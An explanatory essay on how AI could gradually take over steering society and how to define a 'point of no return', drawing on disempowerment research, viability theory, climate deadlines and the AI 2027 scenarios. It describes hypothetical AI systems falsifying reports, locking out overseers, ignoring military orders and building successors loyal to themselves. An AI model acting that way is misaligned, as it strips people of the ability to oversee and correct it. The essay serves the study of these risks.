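# The Point of No Return in a Gradual Handover of the Future to AI

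## What it would mean to hand the future to AI step by step

Handing the future to artificial intelligence (AI) means transferring to AI systems the power to steer society's overall direction. A government, or several acting together, could in principle do this in a single formal act. It could also happen gradually, without anyone deciding on the whole transfer. Firms, ministries, courts and households would pass one decision after another to software that does the job better or more cheaply, until the people nominally in charge could no longer change course.

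In the public dispute over handover in autumn 2026, people often used the word only in its narrower sense. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, used it for a vision common among AI developers in San Francisco, in which humanity entrusts its direction to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort. A long run of ordinary management decisions would be enough for a handover by accumulation, without any such vision.

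### Delegation, handover, takeover, succession

Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person or institution made before, while keeping the power to take it back. For example, a hospital might buy a system that reads patients' records and suggests treatments, with doctors deciding whether to follow the suggestions. If the suggestions turn out badly, the hospital can switch the system off and the doctors can go back to working as they did before.

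Some years later, the system has outperformed the doctors often enough that the management lets it choose the treatments, though a doctor still signs off on them. The hospital could still reverse the arrangement, but this would be harder than before because its younger doctors have never chosen a treatment unaided. Then the management lets the system set the budget, including how many doctors to hire and how much to spend on teaching them to work without it. The board keeps its right to cancel the contract. But if nobody on the staff could run the wards the next morning, the board could hardly use that right, and "delegation" no longer quite describes the arrangement.

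A handover concerns the direction of society as a whole, so one hospital in this condition does not amount to one. Its patients can go elsewhere, other hospitals can lend it doctors, and a health ministry can step in. For a handover, the same thing would have to happen in the ministries, the banks, the army and the press, until no unaffected institution was left to help.

In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize control by force or deceit, against the will of the people who hold it. The hospital's system would be attempting a small takeover if it falsified its reports to the board or locked the administrators out of the accounts. In the story above it did neither, and someone with the authority to do so approved each step.

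Succession is the outcome in which AI systems, rather than humans, determine the long-term future. A takeover or either kind of handover could lead to it. The term doesn't imply that the outcome would be good or bad. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that humans would survive succession for long, but accepts that people might plan for it and try to make it go well. He thinks the chances are worst if humans lose control unintentionally.

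People delegate all the time without losing anything they would miss, so it helps to have a test for when delegation has become something worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes a demanding test, under which humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the course of civilization and has also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI falls short of this, as does a temporary loss of control. The paper uses *H*<sub>agency</sub>(*t*), between 0 and 1, for how much effective influence people have at time *t*, though only as shorthand, without a calibrated scale. *Q*<sub>agency</sub> is the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous AI-driven process is under way. Separating the two is useful because people can have a lot of influence now and still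 be likely to lose it for good. For example, in the year before its last experienced doctors retire, a hospital still has plenty of human influence over treatment, but its prospects of keeping that influence are already poor.

Two related worries concern individuals more than institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "enfeeblement", the gradual loss of people's own abilities through many small acts of reliance on AI, each sensible on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in actual chatbot use, distinguishes an individual user's situation from the more permanent, structural loss that comes when society's central systems no longer have a place for people. A population could suffer that structural loss even if its members kept all their abilities.

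### The gradual disempowerment thesis

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them step by step, without a coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the standard statement of the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by asking why economies and governments now serve people even as well as they do.

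People deliberately steer institutions such as the economy and the state by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these institutions' dependence on people to run them, which nobody designed. They argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

People are both the economy's workers and its customers. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US output, and labor's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a wage too. If AI labor replaces human labor, households lose their wages, and unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, producers lose much of their reason to make what households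 want.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the social scientist Charles Tilly in holding that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. It also limited abuse, since soldiers and police can refuse orders, and even totalitarian states have had to staff their security services with people. The closest thing to a test case is the "rentier state", which gets more of its income from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Such states have been able to pay less attention to their citizens while buying the loyalty of elites and the military. This suggests that rulers become less responsive when they need their citizens less, but it is weaker evidence of how much less, because a rentier state still depends on people to carry out its orders.

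A recipe or a faith has survived only as long as people passed it on, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and spread cultural material, and other AI systems can take it in. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from unrelated companies would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney was a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

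Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into other work. The thesis of a gradual handover depends on the expectation that AI will compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, leaving them less and less other work to move into. A firm that insists on human oversight then loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in its administration and defense falls behind its rivals. Each manager and minister has a good reason, within their own job, to hand over a little more. As people lose economic influence, the firms that gain it can use it to sway politics and public opinion, which makes the loss harder to reverse.

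A gradual handover does not require an AI system that seeks power. According to Mowshowitz, the systems also need not misunderstand or disobey their instructions, revolt, or conspire. Making each system do what its user intends would therefore not solve the problem. The handover is gradual in the sense that no single seizure of power takes place, but it may still be fast. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd of perhaps five to ten years for the whole process.

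The harm would depend on how far the handover went. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in human extinction.

Mowshowitz reads the economist Tyler Cowen's reply to the paper as assuming that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz answers that owners will loosen their control because a system that runs by itself earns more than one that waits for approval, and he would add this to the thesis as an explicit premise. He also doubts the weight the thesis gives to governments' dependence on tax revenue. He thinks people's ability to withhold their work or rebel matters more, and that AI would remove this ability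 too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that in the gradual scenarios society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone resists. Throughout the history of technology, people have reinterpreted inventions, organized against them or changed the terms of their use. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. He argues that scenarios are unlikely to come true as written if they include only the developments that make matters worse and none that would check them.

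Kulveit and colleagues did ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answered "not necessarily", because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state spill over into one another. For instance, people might turn to the state to protect their place in the economy while companies that profit from replacing them lobby it not to. The disagreement is therefore about whether organized resistance could withstand pressure from several sides at once, and neither side has shown whether it could. Jedlička's objection is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues themselves hold that people can still intervene.

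A shorter version of the thesis, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the thesis in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

### Earlier forms of the idea

People worried about gradually losing control to machines before computers existed. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the subject, counts him among at least three writers in the two decades after 1860 who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve. Butler argued that people were building their own successors by improving machines a little every day, and that machines would one day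 keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and added that if this was already impossible, that proved human servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. His test of irreversibility is certainly too strict, since it implies that Victorian Britain had already lost control of its future to steam engines.

The closest version of the present thesis comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted the passage in *Wired* after Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more of their decisions because the results were better, without voluntarily handing over power or having machines seize it. Eventually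 the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for humans to make, and by then switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but still felt obliged to answer his reasoning. He also asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's related forecast that humans would merge with robots. Hillis tried to reassure him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, but Joy was not reassured.

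In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea a mechanism drawn from machine learning. Trial and error works well on goals that someone can measure quickly and badly on the rest. It can reduce the number of reported crimes more easily than the number of crimes. In his scenario, as institutions rely on such methods, their targets drift away from what people cared about, and correcting the targets becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People really do get richer for a while. Christiano thought there might never be a discrete point at which a consensus recognized that things had gone wrong. In a comment under the post, he described this period as the last in which people could still have averted the outcome, and thought it might look quite brief to an onlooker. The other half of the post describes AI systems that do seek influence, and military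 leaders who one day issue an order and find it ignored. A slow loss of control can thus make a sudden one possible. Six years later, Kulveit and colleagues chiefly added an account of why institutions had served people in the first place.

### Whether there is a moment, and why it matters

It may be hard to identify a moment at which such a process becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues describe an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, but they say research is still needed on the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised. In the hospital, too, it is hard to name the day when the board could no longer use its right to cancel in practice.

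Writers who describe nearly the same process disagree about whether a handover without such a moment would be voluntary. Mowshowitz describes people "voluntarily" granting AI systems more and more power, while the passage that Joy reprinted says that people would not hand over power voluntarily but would drift into it. At the hospital, someone consented to each step, but nobody consented to the steps as a whole because nobody proposed them together. Teslo raises a similar problem with a deliberate handover, since she cannot see at what point most of humanity would get to agree to it.

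The usual signs of a healthy society would be a poor warning of the loss before it is complete. Under relative disempowerment, output grows, crime may fall and public services may improve, while elections continue as before but have less effect on what happens.

These questions matter in practice because the tools societies use to refuse things need something specific to act on. A public vote needs a proposal and a polling day, a veto needs an act to block, and a treaty needs a line whose crossing the parties can detect. A parliament can reject a bill that would give an AI system control of the national budget, but it isn't asked whether one more department may renew a software contract. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which control passes to automated companies after people fail to agree on when to slow down and by how much.

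A society can prepare a safeguard for the decisive moment of a handover, but if there is no such moment, the safeguard will never be used. Rules then have to apply earlier, to particular uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some such rules, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on the assets that AI systems may own. They expect these rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. Following each rule means forgoing some of the value that AI would bring, and the more value is lost, the stronger the incentive to get around the rule.

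## What a point of no return is

In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He argued that people should try to predict this day rather than the day AI takes over, because by the time AI systems hold political power, that ability may have been lost years earlier.

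He gave three examples of how the point of no return could come before any takeover. In the first, developers still keep a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to build and release their own. In the second, which is closest to a gradual handover, many limited AI systems have spread through the economy, and they make so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments no longer take warnings about AI seriously.

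Kokotajlo was thinking about career plans. A student who intends to spend six years on a doctorate before working on AI safety needs to know whether the work could still change anything by then. The date of the takeover would be the wrong deadline, because the chance to change the outcome could end earlier.

He added that influence might disappear over several years rather than in one day, and that this might already have begun. In the comments under the post, he explained that he measured the loss against the influence people hold now. So even someone who thinks the best chances passed decades ago can have a point of no return ahead of them, when people lose most of the influence they still have.

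If people keep updating this baseline, the point of no return keeps moving further into the future. Suppose a group loses 10 percent of its remaining influence every year and sets the point of no return at the day when it will have a tenth of its present influence. That day is about 22 years away. If the group recalculates in ten years, starting from the smaller influence it has then, the day will again be about 22 years away. The date stays put only if the group fixes the baseline or defines the point of no return by the outcome that its influence was supposed to prevent.

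The writer Zack M. Davis made a more basic objection in the comments. He argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, so it is part of somebody's plan rather than a fact about the world that people could discover before planning. His example was a falling ball with a mass of 1 kg. The moment when it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what there is to stop it with. If the ball starts from rest and air resistance is negligible, its momentum after *t* seconds is 9.8 × *t* kg·m/s. A net that holds up to 49 kg·m/s can catch it until 5 seconds into the fall, and a net that holds 98 can catch it until 10 seconds. It would make no sense to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net's strength.

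Kokotajlo replied that he agreed but had not made this mistake, since his definition already referred to a "we" with a certain amount of influence. Davis still expected influence over real events to be so complicated that there would probably be no usefully identifiable point of no return, and he thought that finding a clean one would be surprising and need explaining. He added that if someone is as pessimistic as Kokotajlo, most of the loss should already have happened, some of it when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

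Kokotajlo's practical advice still holds despite the objection, because whatever net people have, their last chance to use it comes before the ball lands. But the objection does show that *the* point of no return is not one date that everybody is approaching together. Davis also doubts that there would be a useful date even for one group with known means, but that depends on how steeply the group's influence falls. Each net has an exact deadline, whereas a society's influence may fade so evenly that any date is somewhat arbitrary. The term would then be vague in the way that many ordinary words are.

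### Four things to specify

A definition that meets Davis's objection has to specify whose power is in question (*G*, for group), which interventions they have (*M*, for means), which outcome they want to avoid (*O*), and what probability of success they would settle for (*p*). The point of no return *T* is then

*T*(*G*, *M*, *O*, *p*) = max { *t* : max<sub>*m* ∈ *M*</sub> Pr(*G* prevents or undoes *O* | *G* starts *m* at time *t*) ≥ *p* }

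*T* is the latest date *t* at which the group, having done nothing before, could still start a plan *m* with at least probability *p* of success. In the ball example, *G* is whoever holds the net, *M* contains only the net, *O* is the ball hitting the ground, and *p* can be 1 because no chance is involved. *T* is 5 or 10 seconds, depending on the net. If the chance of success drops below *p* and later recovers, the earlier drop isn't the point of no return, because the group could still turn back later.

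*G* is harder to identify when the subject is humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity differs in kind from a large organization because it has no defined locus of authority and nobody set its goals. Those goals emerge from the dealings of billions of people through markets, culture and institutions. If everyone on Earth acted together, they could switch off almost anything, so *T* for that imaginary group lies far in the future. However, no existing body can order everyone to act, and *T* comes earlier for any actual government or alliance. Whether humanity can still turn back therefore depends on which of these groups is meant.

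The means in *M* should also be limited to plans that the group could find and carry out. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that, in an extreme sense, people could always type in the code of a superintelligent AI that is friendly to them. Nothing in physics prevents this, and if *M* included it, there would never be a point of no return. *M* can also grow as people learn more. Another commenter observed that people can steer less each year but understand better where they are steering, so new knowledge may move *T* later even as they lose power.

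One possible outcome *O* is the permanent loss of human agency, which Sienicki and Sienicki describe as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Another is that a particular hospital can no longer treat patients without its AI system. The hospital may pass its point of no return decades before humanity reaches one, or humanity may never reach one.

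### Safe states and recoverable states

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory, a branch of mathematics about keeping a changing system within a set of desirable states. Its main concept is the viability kernel, which Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) define in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* as the set of every starting state from which some choice of controls keeps the system within the desirable states forever.

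A system can be in a desirable state and still be outside the kernel. A car driving at 100 km/h toward a cliff 20 meters away is still on the road and undamaged, but it needs more than 40 meters to stop. If *O* is leaving the desirable set, the last moment to prevent *O* is when the system leaves the kernel, and the system may still look fine then.

A companion concept, the capture basin, covers whether an outcome can be undone. It contains all the states from which the system can reach a chosen target in finite time. Once a system has left the kernel, it is too late to keep it out of the undesirable region, but someone can still bring it back while it remains in the capture basin of the desirable set.

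This version has no room for chance. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, replaced the demand for certainty with a confidence level β, which corresponds to *p* above. Their kernel contains the states from which some rule for choosing actions keeps the system within bounds until a final date with probability at least β. They compute it backwards. On the final date, a state gets a value of 1 if it is within bounds and 0 if it isn't. One step earlier, each state within bounds gets the highest expected value that any available action leads to, and so on back to the present. The result is the best achievable chance of staying within bounds, which is then compared with β. Over long periods, the choice of β can decide whether a state counts as viable. If every year brings a 1 percent risk that no action can remove, the chance of lasting 40 years is about 67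 percent, so the state is viable if β is 50 percent, but it is already too late if β is 90 percent.

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) drew finer distinctions in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, with the Earth's environment and economy in mind. They picture humanity in a rowing boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark country, where the sun stands for acceptable living conditions. In places they call shelters, the boat stays in the sun even if nobody rows. From the upstream part of the river the crew can still reach a shelter, though sometimes only by crossing the dark. Farther down are rapids too strong to row back up. Below the rapids the crew can still find backwaters, where they can stay in the sun as long as they keep rowing. In the worst region, a trench, they can never reach the sun again. Passing the rapids and entering a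 trench are both irreversible, but entering a trench also rules out acceptable living conditions for good. Heitzig and colleagues' example of a backwater is a "machine world", in which people control nature down to the smallest detail and can never stop, because they have changed the ecosystem irreversibly.

The same distinctions apply to a hospital that relies on AI. If its doctors stay competent only because the hospital makes them work regularly without the system, it is like a crew that has to row to stay in the sun. The hospital could instead switch the system off for a year and retrain everyone. Patients would get worse treatment that year, but keeping doctors competent afterwards would take less special effort. Heitzig and colleagues call this choice between uninterrupted good conditions and eventual safety the lake dilemma. Kittel and colleagues add that in some lakes the current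 lets the crew put off the choice indefinitely, while in others there is a deadline. For the hospital, the deadline might be the retirement of the last doctors able to do the retraining.

### The last date for climate action

Nobody has a model of society good enough to locate these boundaries for a handover to AI. Even for much simpler systems, the computation soon becomes unmanageable as variables are added, and Kittel and colleagues demonstrated their method on a model with three. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) uses the definition from stochastic viability theory but avoids mapping every possible state by estimating the probabilities from the output of a climate model. Its point of no return is the first year in which even the most extreme reduction of greenhouse gases on a given list comes too late. The paper allows for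 two delays. Emissions start to fall only some years after a decision, for technical and political reasons, and greenhouse gas concentrations keep rising for a time after that.

In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) then calculated when the point of no return falls for the Paris Agreement targets. They built a small model with random variation and fitted it to the average and spread of a large set of full climate models. In their scenarios, emissions grow by 1 percent a year until governments act, and then the share of renewable energy rises at a steady pace. For each year in which action could start, they calculated the probability that warming would be below the target in 2100. The point of no return is the first starting year for which this probability is below the required level.

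For the target of 2 °C, without any later removal of carbon dioxide from the air, they found these dates:

| Rise in the renewable share once action starts | 50% chance of success | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 5 percentage points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Complete switch at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

Faster action moves the date later. For a 67 percent chance of meeting the target, raising the pace from 2 to 5 percentage points a year delays it by ten years, and an immediate end to fossil fuel use, which Aengenheyster and colleagues treat as the physical limit, adds six more. Requiring a 95 percent chance instead makes the date thirteen years earlier in every case. Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide later in the century would shift the 2035 date to 2042. The choice of target matters even more.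 For 1.5 °C at the slowest pace and a 67 percent chance, the date was 2018, the year the paper appeared.

Two people could therefore agree on all the physics and still disagree about whether the point has passed. In 2026, someone who wants a 95 percent chance of staying below 2 °C and thinks governments can manage only 2 points a year would say that it passed four years ago. Someone who accepts a 67 percent chance and thinks governments can manage 5 points a year would say that it is 19 years away.

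The chance of meeting the 2 °C target declines smoothly as action is delayed. At the slowest pace, it is 67 percent if action starts in 2035 and 47 percent if it starts in 2040. The point of no return is the date when the chance falls to a level that people have chosen, so nothing sudden happens to the climate on any of these dates. The dates are uncertain by at most a few years, according to Aengenheyster and colleagues, although they concede that their simplified treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide may make the dates slightly too late. They also expect that people will recognize the crossing of a temperature threshold only in hindsight.

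The climate calculation had a measurable outcome, a target set by treaty and decades of work on the physics. A society-wide handover to AI has none of these, but the calculation can be quite simple for a single organization.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people at a power company can run its grid without AI. An AI system now does the work, so the company doesn't replace those who leave, and 12 percent of the remaining staff go each year. At least 40 are needed to resume manual operation. After *t* years there are 100 × 0.88<sup>*t*</sup> people left, and this reaches 40 when

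*t* = ln 0.4 / ln 0.88 ≈ 7.2 years.

If the company could stop the departures on the day it decided to, it could wait until then. But it first has to win budget approval, negotiate new contracts and persuade people to stay, and meanwhile they keep leaving. If the departures stop 3 years after the decision, the last date to decide is year 4.2. At that time the company still has 59 people who can run the grid, 19 more than it needs, and the AI system is working well, so nothing is visibly wrong. A board that waits until the number is close to 40 will have waited too long. If the delay is only 1 year, the last date is year 6.2, with 45 people left. Each year cut from the delay gives the board one more year to decide, much as a faster energy transition gives governments more time.

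The result is more sensitive to the minimum number of staff, which the company may not know because it hasn't run the grid by hand for years. If running it by hand takes 60 people instead of 40, the staff falls to the minimum after 4.0 years. With the 3-year delay, the board then has to decide by year 1.0, when 88 people are still there.

Chance also moves the date earlier. The example so far assumes that exactly 12 percent leave every year. If each person instead has a 12 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, a company that decides in year 4.2 has only slightly better than even odds of having at least 40 people when the departures stop. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to decide by about year 2.8, when it can expect to have 70 people.

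All these dates assume that the company can only try to stop people from leaving. If it can also rehire retired staff or borrow engineers from a neighboring company that still runs its grid by hand, it has more time.

### Impossible, too costly, or unwanted

After year 7.2 the company cannot restore manual operation by keeping the staff it has. It could still train new people, perhaps over several years and at great expense. Whether it has passed the point of no return depends on whether *M* includes that plan. People often call a change impossible to undo when they mean that undoing it would cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

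*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" of this kind. Beyond it, institutions cannot rebuild lost human skills through their normal processes, because the spending required would be too large and sustained to be rational for them. This threshold is useful, but it is based on cost. Governments at war have spent sums they would have called impossible a year earlier. An emergency could therefore widen *M* and put a lost option back within reach, so the reversibility threshold should not be read as the last date on which anyone could act.

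Reversing a handover can be possible in principle but take so long that no living person would see it. In the mathematical model of *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. When almost nothing is left, relearning almost stops, and a society that has delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to get it back. This is an extreme form of hysteresis, in which undoing the last change does not restore the earlier state. The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the skill that remains among them. A society with good textbooks, or with neighbors who had kept the skill, might recover much faster.

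An essay disputed on the web forum LessWrong distinguished a hard point of no return, at which AI systems can prevent people from turning them off, from a soft one, at which people no longer want to turn them off. People might not want to because the economy and the armed forces have become entangled with the systems, or because they have romantic relationships with them. The essayist thought the soft point would probably come first and would be about as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

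One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed already. Another brought up GPT-4o, which OpenAI discontinued when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because the public liked it. The episode shows that customers can become attached to a system and that a company may give in to them, but not that the company could never have withdrawn the model.

A third reader asked how a lack of will could be a point of no return, since political will comes and goes, and a shock could create plenty where there is none today. He imagined mass unemployment leading voters to elect opponents of AI, although he worried that four years between elections might be too long. He also imagined China's leader deciding that superintelligent AI had to be stopped and demanding international negotiations under threat of war. The essayist found it hard to imagine any single country taking the lead.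 He clarified that the soft point is a state in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains, which is a stronger condition than a current lack of interest in regulation.

In the formula, *T* depends on the best plan the group could choose, whether or not it is likely to choose it. A parliament that could ban a system but prefers not to has not reached a point of no return, however firm its preference. It may have reached one if the independent press, courts and opposition parties through which it could change its mind have stopped working. Anyone who claims that the soft point has passed therefore has to show that people can no longer change their minds, and a poll showing that they like their AI systems is not enough.

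The answer also depends on whose power we mean. Kokotajlo's "we" was a small number of people worried about AI, and in two of his three examples they lose because other people won't listen. For such a group, other people's unwillingness is an obstacle, and it may well be one they can't overcome. But the voters who refuse to listen can still elect a government that would switch the systems off.

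## One decision or many small ones

How much a newly elected government could take back from AI systems depends on what earlier governments handed over. They may have let the systems make decisions or put them in a position to refuse orders, and either can happen without the other. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, proposed names for these two kinds of handover in a draft it posted for comment.

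### Trust handoff and decision handoff

In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to take control and rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, people let AI systems make the important decisions, even if a human still signs them.

People already hand over both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who has an AI write most of a program hands over trust if the AI is capable of hiding security holes that the programmer wouldn't notice. The programmer can still decide how the program should work, but hands over those decisions too by giving the AI only a general goal and accepting any suggestion that doesn't look absurd after two seconds. A hospital whose AI system chooses the treatments hands over both, since the system makes the decisions and could also harm the patients.

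The large examples come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that imagines month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. By September 2027, many thousands of copies of its best system, Agent-4, are running in the company's data centers. Agent-4 programs and hacks better than any human, has worked on the security of its own network and advises the company's leaders on strategy. It is now designing its successor, Agent-5, and is responsible for giving it the right goals. Agent-4 seems loyal, but if it isn't, it and its descendants may well end up controlling the world. Relying on Agent-4 in this way is a large trust handoff, although the company's leaders still give the orders.

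The handoff of the large decision comes in July 2028, in a version of the story where the company slows down and builds a safer line of systems. One of these, Safer-4, which answers to a human Oversight Committee, negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect. The committee has learned not to object, because whenever members did so in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, so their objections only caused delay.

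Kokotajlo's team explains the difference with the example of a charity hiring a chief executive. A candidate who might lie to the board, push out critics and eventually become impossible to fire is dangerous even if the job looks modest at first. A candidate who would obey every instruction may still have different values or a greater taste for risk than the board. The board could trust that candidate completely and still want to keep the important decisions for itself.

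Similarly, a government could trust an AI system for years before letting it set policy. It could also hand over trust without noticing, because a human still signed every decision. This is one reason the team wants separate words for the two. A company that plans to hand over trust as soon as possible can truthfully tell its critics that the AI will stay in the data center and that humans will make all the important decisions.

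The team expects most of the powerful actors in AI to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. These actors may have strong motives for handing over trust. In an arms race close to war, an AI strategist might look safer than a human one, and two rival governments might rely on well-tested AI systems to keep an agreement because neither trusts the other's future leaders. Meanwhile, people may keep a human in the loop long after that human mostly slows things down. There would then be an awkward period when AI systems could take over the world if they tried, but people still made decisions that the systems could make better and faster. The team isn't confident about this forecast, and calling the decisions late involves a judgment about values, since someone who thinks people should govern themselves even when they do it worse would disagree.

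People may still be able to reverse a trust handoff, so it isn't in itself a point of no return. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) summarizes the slower of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has the wrong goals and shuts it down. But after a handoff, people's chance of taking trust back depends on what the system will do. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that it would let them switch it off, and nothing else stands in their way. The point of no return has then passed for anyone who demands a 95 percent chance of success, but not for anyone who would settle for 67 percent. The 90 percent estimate is also hard to check without trying to switch the system off.

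One reader of the draft suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff". A president might make every decision personally, but base them all on briefings and analyses that Agent-4 wrote. Agent-4 would then settle a good deal by selecting the facts and listing the options, even though the president had formally handed over no decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar for a whole society. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his worry that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer. A president could test for the problem by putting the same question to advisers who don't use Agent-4. If no such advisers were left, the president would have no independent way to tell good advice from bad.

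### Moments that people could recognize

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, centers on one decision. In October 2027, a leak to the press causes public outrage, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to pause, so the two decisions differ by only two members' votes.

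The committee, however, is voting on whether to take away a position Agent-4 already holds, so the vote is not a handover. The fork also partly reflects how the story was written. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the grim ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises, so they needed a point where the two diverged. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which makes such a vote plausible but is weak evidence that a real handover would include one.

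A lab's decision to let AI design the next model is a stronger candidate, because somebody has to start the process. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call AI research done entirely by AI systems an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They argue that controlling the recursion means controlling its first step, because nobody can test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster, and there may be no way back to a safer arrangement.

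CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, thinks its strategy leads to a step of this kind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 expects the company to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control and then use its lead to do safety research. After this pause, it would complete the intelligence explosion and stake everything on one decisive act. If so, the company would go ahead on a particular day.

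Anthropic's disclosures make it harder to identify the day when AI starts building its successors on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic said that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the line should be. Writing code is only one part of building a model, but if AI took over the other parts as gradually, the last human contribution could disappear without anyone announcing that fully autonomous development had begun.

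Armed forces work by explicit authorization, so an order that let weapons choose and attack targets without human approval would be dated and signed, which could make it easy to recognize. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Amodei had argued in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. On this reasoning, the adversary would largely determine when the order was given. The order would also be hard to reverse because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a state that removed AI from its military would endanger its own security. But it would cover only the armed forces, and a country could give it while people still ran the courts, the economy and the elections.

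Governments could also arrange the moment in advance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a 2029 deal in which the US and China agree not to race each other to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040. When the proposal came out in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described its aim as giving the world time to get ready. Under such a deal, people could debate any large handover openly for more than a decade before deciding on it.

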